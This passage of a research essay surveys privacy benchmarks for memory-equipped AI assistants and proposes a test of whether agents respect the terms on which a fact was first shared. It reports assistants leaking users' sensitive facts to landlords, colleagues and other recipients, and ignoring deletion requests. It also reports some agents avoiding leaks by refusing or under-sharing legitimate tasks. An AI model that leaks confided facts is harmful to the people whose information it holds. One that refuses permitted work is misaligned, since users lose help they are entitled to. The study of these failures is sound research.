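Labels and checks take work to build and sometimes hold back a fact that would have helped. To find out whether they are worth it, a developer has to count how often the agent uses a fact where it doesn't belong and how often it leaves out a fact it should have used.

Several benchmarks since late 2025 count both kinds, and assistants do badly on most of them. But the benchmarks don't show whether it helps to respect the terms on which Maya or Ben first shared something.

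### Ten invented people

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) uses ten invented people with an average of 147 facts each. For each person, the researchers drew three life events, such as a promotion or an affair, from a list. A language model then wrote facts about those events in nine areas of life, including health, money and housing. Each fact became a one-sentence memory. The researchers also wrote 49 tasks, each with a recipient, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord. About 45 were usable for each person.

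To decide which facts belonged in which message, the researchers had GPT-5 play three characters from Alan Westin's privacy surveys. The "fundamentalist" distrusts organisations that ask for personal data, the "pragmatic" weighs the benefits against the intrusion, and the "unconcerned" readily gives up privacy for convenience. GPT-5 judged each combination of fact and task ten times in each role, and the researchers kept a label only if all the answers agreed. For the average task, this left about 7 facts that the message needed and 84 that it should not contain, while the other 56 or so don't affect the score.

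The model under test receives all the memories and writes the message. A second model then checks which facts the message reveals. Let R(y, a) be 1 if message y reveals fact a, and 0 otherwise. Let Tₐ be the tasks for which a is inappropriate, and let y(t, i) be the model's i-th attempt at task t. Then

Violation@n = average over all facts a of max { R(y(t, i), a) : t ∈ Tₐ, i ≤ n }

A fact counts as a violation if it appears in even one message where it doesn't belong. The second measure, *completeness*, is the average share of the necessary facts that a message includes.

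| Model | Violation@5 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-5's score means about a quarter of a person's facts reached at least one wrong recipient over roughly 45 tasks with five attempts at each. It is not the share of messages that contained a violation. The checking model also counted only facts a message stated in full, so a letter that mentioned Maya's "medication" without naming lithium would have passed.

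The models usually found the right area of life but not the right details within it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial facts it needed and 14.3% of those it didn't need. One message to a landlord about a lease revealed that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended.

Privacy instructions in the prompt mostly made GPT-5 share less of everything. The strictest, which told it to include only the absolute minimum, reduced both violations and completeness. An instruction that stressed success increased both. Reasoning before answering worked better, at least for a version of Qwen-3, whose violations fell with hardly any loss of completeness.

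There seem to be no published CIMemories scores for the leading models of 2026, and later studies have mostly used the benchmark to examine training methods and defences. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a training method that kept the violations of a small model, Qwen3-4B, below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% without it. However, *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model trained to be more helpful may start to volunteer sensitive memories, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

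### How violations accumulate

After one task, GPT-5 had revealed only 0.1% of the facts to a wrong recipient. After 40 tasks the figure was 9.6%, and with five attempts at each task it was 25.1%. Some growth of this kind is simple arithmetic. If an assistant reveals a fact with probability p at each opportunity, and the opportunities are independent, the probability that it reveals the fact at least once in n opportunities is

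1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an assistant keeps Maya's lithium out of 19 letters in 20 (p = 5%), the chance of at least one disclosure in five letters (n = 5) is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. In 40 letters, it is about 87%.

Some facts are more likely to leak than others. If every fact had the same 9.6% chance of leaking in each pass through the 40 tasks, about 40% of them would have leaked over five passes (1 − 0.904⁵). The actual figure was 25.1%, so some facts must have leaked repeatedly while others hardly ever did. A developer who identified the leak-prone facts could prevent much of the harm with a few strict rules.

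### Comparing memory systems

CIMemories puts every memory in the prompt, so it tests the model's discretion rather than a memory system. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) compared different memory systems using the same language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They tested two existing frameworks, Mem0 and Letta; HippoRAG 2, which stores facts in a graph; and their own prototype, MilaMem. They also tested an agent without memory and one with the most recent history in its prompt.

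In the privacy test, the agent drafted 729 emails and chat messages. Existing labels marked 1,914 details as off limits and 2,110 as suitable to share. The researchers then repeated the test on MilaMem with a *recall policy*. Under this policy, a language model checks each retrieved memory and passes on sensitive information only if the task clearly needs it.

| Memory | Messages with a leak | Helpful messages | Helpful and free of leaks |
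|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| Recent history in the prompt | 69.0% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
| Mem0 | 68.9% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Letta | 62.3% | 76.3% | 23.2% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 71.7% | 94.8% | 26.8% |
| MilaMem | 57.6% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with a recall policy | 31.8% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

The recall policy nearly halved the share of messages with a leak, to almost a third, and lowered helpfulness by less than five percentage points. Without the policy, every form of memory produced fewer messages that were both helpful and free of leaks than having no memory did. The researchers tried the policy only with MilaMem, so the gain might be different for Mem0 or Letta, and they ran each configuration only once.

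HEAMS also tests how much control users have over the memory. When a user asked what the memory held on a topic, the five systems with memory scored between 66% and 84% for complete and accurate answers. They did much worse at deletion. MilaMem carried out 47 of 100 requests to forget a fact, Letta carried out 19, and the others carried out none. A request counted as carried out only if the agent had known the fact beforehand. Without that condition, the agent with no memory would have passed 94 of the 100 tests.

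The zeros are partly due to how the researchers connected the systems. Mem0 can delete individual records, for example, but their connecting software didn't give the agent that function. No system succeeded with more than 3.7% of corrections, though this test was demanding. Its questions were about facts that depended on the corrected one, and an answer failed if it mentioned the old version alongside the new. If Maya stopped taking lithium, the assistant would similarly have to work out which of its warnings no longer applied.

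The benchmark doesn't yet cover recall rules that users set themselves, such as a limit Maya might put on how information about her medication is used.

### Answers that only the user sees

Memories can leak into a message to a landlord, but they can also turn up where they don't belong when Maya is alone with her assistant, planning a dinner. Pulipaka and colleagues designed PersistBench for such situations. Of its 500 cases, 200 test whether the assistant keeps memories from one part of the user's life out of answers about another, 100 require it to use a memory to answer well, and 200 test whether stored beliefs make it agree with the user too readily.

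The median model let an unrelated memory affect its answers in 53% of cases in the first group, with rates ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. A case counted as a failure if any of three answers went wrong, so the accumulation formula applies here too. A 53% failure rate over three answers implies a rate of at least 22% per answer, and more if some cases are riskier than others.

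The 100 cases that need a memory show whether a model avoids intrusions by ignoring its memory. GPT-4o had intrusions in 13% of cases, but it failed to make full use of a helpful memory in 53% of the cases that needed one. Claude Opus 4.5 had intrusions in 18% and failed to make full use of a helpful memory in only 2%. The researchers' strictest similarity filter removed every intrusion, but the models then failed in 97% of the cases that needed a memory.

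These percentages overstate how often memories intrude in ordinary use, because the researchers varied the memories and questions and kept the combinations that made other models fail. The differences between models are more informative than the percentages themselves.

### Agents that serve several people

Ben's news is at risk because Maya's assistant also talks to Ana. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) contains 265 scenarios in which a team at work shares an agent system. Each fact has one label for whether the task needs it and another for who may know it. For instance, when scheduling a meeting, the system may reveal that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that they have a medical appointment.

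The tests covered eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In every arrangement, the model either revealed something it shouldn't have or failed to collect a fact the task required in at least 79.6% of runs. This measure is harsh because a single error fails the whole run, but every task could be solved without any violation.

Giving each person a separate agent reduced leaks, but adding memory then shifted them from the agents' messages into memory. With GPT-5.6 Sol, agents that had both a private and a shared store collected 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed. They also sent each other fewer inappropriate facts, so a test of their messages alone would have shown an improvement. But the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong person's agent, counting facts stored in memory, rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions.

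Most of the leaked facts seemed relevant to the task. When a single agent handled everything, GPT-5.6 Sol revealed only 0.2% of the personal facts that had nothing to do with the task. It revealed 35.7% of the private details attached to useful facts and 42.9% of the facts that seemed to bear on the decision but didn't. An agent is more likely to mention Maya's lithium in a letter about late rent than in one about a broken boiler, because illness could explain the debt.

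### Pressure and refusals

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin et al., 2026) simulates offices in which an agent searches emails, chats and meeting notes before it writes to someone. Its 125 cases cover messages to superiors, subordinates, peers, other departments and outsiders. Each case mixes facts that the recipient needs with facts that the sender should withhold. Depending on the model, 15.8% to 50.9% of cases ended in a violation. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it conveyed only 53% of what the recipients needed.

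Fu and colleagues also used the benchmark to test how GPT-5 responds to pressure from users, who either told it to be thorough or listed the sources it should consult. Listing the sources nearly doubled the violation rate, and GPT-5 conveyed less of the necessary information. Maya puts her assistant under similar pressure when she asks for the most persuasive letter possible.

Agents can also avoid leaks by refusing to do the task. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, correct for this in AgentCIBench, a test of agents that work across a user's calendar, messages, to-do list and other apps. If L is the share of all scenarios with a leak and R is the share that the agent refused, the leak rate among the tasks it attempted is

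L / (1 − R)

The average leak rate across 15 agents and 117 scenarios was 67.9%, with refused scenarios counted in the total. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of scenarios, but it refused 41.9% of them and leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although both completed most of their tasks, so task completion is a poor guide to whether an agent will leak information.

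Prompts helped more in AgentCIBench than in CIMemories. When three agents were told to name the recipient and what was suitable for that person before writing, their average leak rate on attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of messages with all the necessary information rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. A similar prompt in CI-Work reduced GPT-5's violation rate only from 27.8% to 22.1%, and GPT-5 conveyed less of the necessary information. One possible reason for the difference is that CI-Work buries sensitive facts in long documents, while AgentCIBench presents short, separate items. Neither benchmark tests long-term memory, so both provide only indirect evidence of how an agent would use stored facts.

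### Who decides what counts as a violation

Goel and Gurevych describe a user who says that Nora wants a status update and asks the agent to send her what remains on the to-do list. Claude Opus 4.7 sent all 12 items. The benchmark counts this as a leak because four of the items, including reminders about a plumber and a vet, did not concern Nora. Many people would agree, but others would say that the agent did what the user asked.

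CIMemories avoids such disputes by discarding every label on which the three characters differed, but this removes about 38% of the combinations of fact and task, probably the ones that call for the most judgement. GPT-5 played all three characters, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people would be, and the benchmark partly measures how well GPT-5 follows its own labels.

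Hannoon and colleagues raise more practical objections. They found that a large part of the released data had empty labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. The researchers' decision to leave disputed combinations unlabelled may explain some of the empty labels. Many memories also make sense only when read together. One profile introduces a man by name and afterwards calls him "he", so a system that retrieves only a later memory can't tell whom it concerns.

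Other teams checked their labels with people. In CI-Work, annotators agreed with between 82.5% and 95% of the labels. In PiSAs, annotators agreed with 86.5% of the labels on what a task needs and 80.6% of those on who may know a fact, though this check covered only the scenarios about information technology. With separate agents and no memory, most of the models violated between 10% and 17% of the labels on who may know a fact. Since annotators rejected nearly one in five of these labels, some of the violations may be disagreements about the norm. HEAMS took its privacy labels from an earlier dataset without checking them independently.

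Invented users cause a different distortion, because they may have more secrets in memory than real users. The average CIMemories task includes 84 facts that the message should not contain, whereas few of the real ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues analysed concerned health. Mireshghallah's team found that adding inappropriate facts to the memory steadily increased GPT-5's violations without changing completeness. People with fewer secrets in memory may therefore see fewer leaks than the benchmark suggests. Auditing commercial agents directly, as *FORGETMENOT* (2026) does, avoids relying on invented profiles alone.

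### What the benchmarks leave out

Better labels would not fix the main limitation of CIMemories for the question of origin norms. Its correct answer depends on two things, the fact a and the task t, so it can be written as G(a, t). A test of origin norms needs a third input, the terms o of the original disclosure. It also needs cases in which changing only o changes the correct answer:

G(a, t, o₁) ≠ G(a, t, o₂)

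CIMemories has no such cases because it doesn't record how information was disclosed. An assistant that discarded all sharing context could still get a perfect score, so the scores can't show whether respecting origin norms helps or ignoring them causes harm.

| Benchmark | What decides whether the agent may use or share a fact | Role of the original disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| CIMemories | The task and the recipient | None |
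| HEAMS, privacy test | The task and the recipient | None |
| PersistBench | Whether the memory suits the question | None |
| CI-Work | The task and the roles of sender and recipient | None |
| AgentCIBench | The task and the recipient | None |
| PiSAs | The task's rules, and who may know the fact | Partial |

PiSAs comes closest to testing whether an agent reuses a fact in keeping with the context in which it was shared. Someone is allowed to know a fact either because they took part in the conversation where it came up, which is part of its sharing context, or because of their role in the team. The label doesn't show which reason applies. The scenarios also don't repeat the same fact and task while changing only the terms on which the fact was shared.

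Liu's evaluations of the audience rule record who was present at each disclosure, but they use the rule itself to define the correct answer, so they can't show that the rule makes people better off.

### A test of origin norms

The missing test would keep the fact and the later request identical and change only the terms of the disclosure. For Ben's news, it could look like this:

| How the assistant learns that Ben is leaving | Ana asks the group about the autumn | Maya, alone, plans her autumn |
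|---|---|---|
| Ben tells the group | Use | Use |
| Ben says privately that anyone may know | Use | Use |
| Ben says privately that it is only for Maya | Withhold | Use |
| Ben says it privately and states no terms | People decide | Use |

Maya's lithium would need a similar set of test cases. In one version, she says that she is open about her treatment and happy for letters to mention it. In another, she says that the information is only for checking medicines. The landlord's letter should differ between the two versions, but the warning about ibuprofen should stay the same. Requests like the one about her knee are needed as controls to catch systems that treat every stated limit as a reason to stay silent.

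Each system should start from the original conversation instead of a ready-made list of memories. Repeating the test after the system has summarised its memories would show whether the sharing terms survive. To find out what helps, the developer could compare three versions of one assistant: one that stores only the bare fact, one that also puts the terms in the prompt, and one that enforces them with code.

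Two error rates describe the result. Let W be the share of forbidden cases in which the assistant used the fact (wrongful use), and H the share of permitted cases in which it didn't (wrongful withholding). A simple score is

S = 1 − W − H

This comparison uses only the pairs in which the terms change the correct answer. An assistant that kept only "Ben is leaving his job" can't tell the two versions apart, so it uses the fact with the same probability u in both, which gives W = u, H = 1 − u and S = 0. A cautious assistant with u = 10% and a talkative one with u = 90% therefore both score zero. Apart from luck, a system can score above zero only if it responds correctly to the terms, and a perfect system scores 1. Evaluations should still report W and H separately, because revealing Ben's secret may be much worse than failing to mention news he was happy to share.

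HEAMS includes a useful model, a test that combines 96 facts with 12 user rules, such as a ban on keeping health information. Every fact is forbidden under one rule and permitted under the other 11, so a system can't succeed by avoiding topics that sound sensitive. Without enforcement, MilaMem kept everything and would score S = 0. When a language model enforced the rules, MilaMem recalled at most 15.6% of the forbidden facts and lost 15.5% of the permitted ones, so S is at least 0.69. This test covers general rules about what to store, whereas the proposed test would apply the same method to the terms on which a particular piece of information was shared and to how it is later used.

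The correct answer is fairly clear when the terms are explicit, but not when Ben has left them unstated. Several people should judge the unstated cases, some from Ben's position and some from Maya's or Ana's. The researchers should keep the cases where the judges disagree and report them separately, because an assistant will meet such cases too. Asking may be the assistant's best response, and it should count as a third outcome. But asking Ben in front of Ana whether it may mention his new plans counts as wrongful use.

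A high S would show that a system respects origin norms. To learn whether respecting them helps, the researchers would also need to show people the outcomes, without saying which system produced them, and ask whether they were acceptable. If people in Ben's position objected to the system that followed his terms just as often as to one that didn't, those terms would matter less than the theory predicts.

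### What zero failures would prove

Suppose an assistant goes through 79 such cases without a single wrongful use. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁷⁹. The largest p that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)⁷⁹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/79) ≈ 3.7%

With 95% confidence, then, the failure rate is below about 4%. The approximation 3/n gives 3.8%. Even with no failures in the test, the true rate could still be 3.7%, which would mean about a 78% chance of at least one failure in 40 uses. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the assistant would have to pass about 3,000 independent cases without failing.

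The bound adds little to the clean result in Liu's 79 scenarios because that result follows from the code, but it matters for systems that rely on a model's judgement.

Independence is hard to achieve, because researchers often write a few situations and then vary them. The 117 scenarios in AgentCIBench, for example, grew from 28 initial ideas. If all the variations on an idea passed or failed together, 117 clean results would be worth only 28, and the upper bound would rise from 2.5% to about 10%. The truth usually lies somewhere in between. For groups of m cases each, statisticians estimate the effective number as

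n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how strongly the results within a group agree, from 0 for independent cases to 1 for identical results. A test without failures can't reveal ρ, since every result is the same. The safe choice is to count each group once.

In the proposed test, all the versions of Ben's story would form one group. They are useful for comparing terms because everything else stays the same, but together they add only one independent case to the bound. Running the same story five times adds no more cases, because the repeats show how consistently the assistant handles Ben's news, not how it would handle someone else's.
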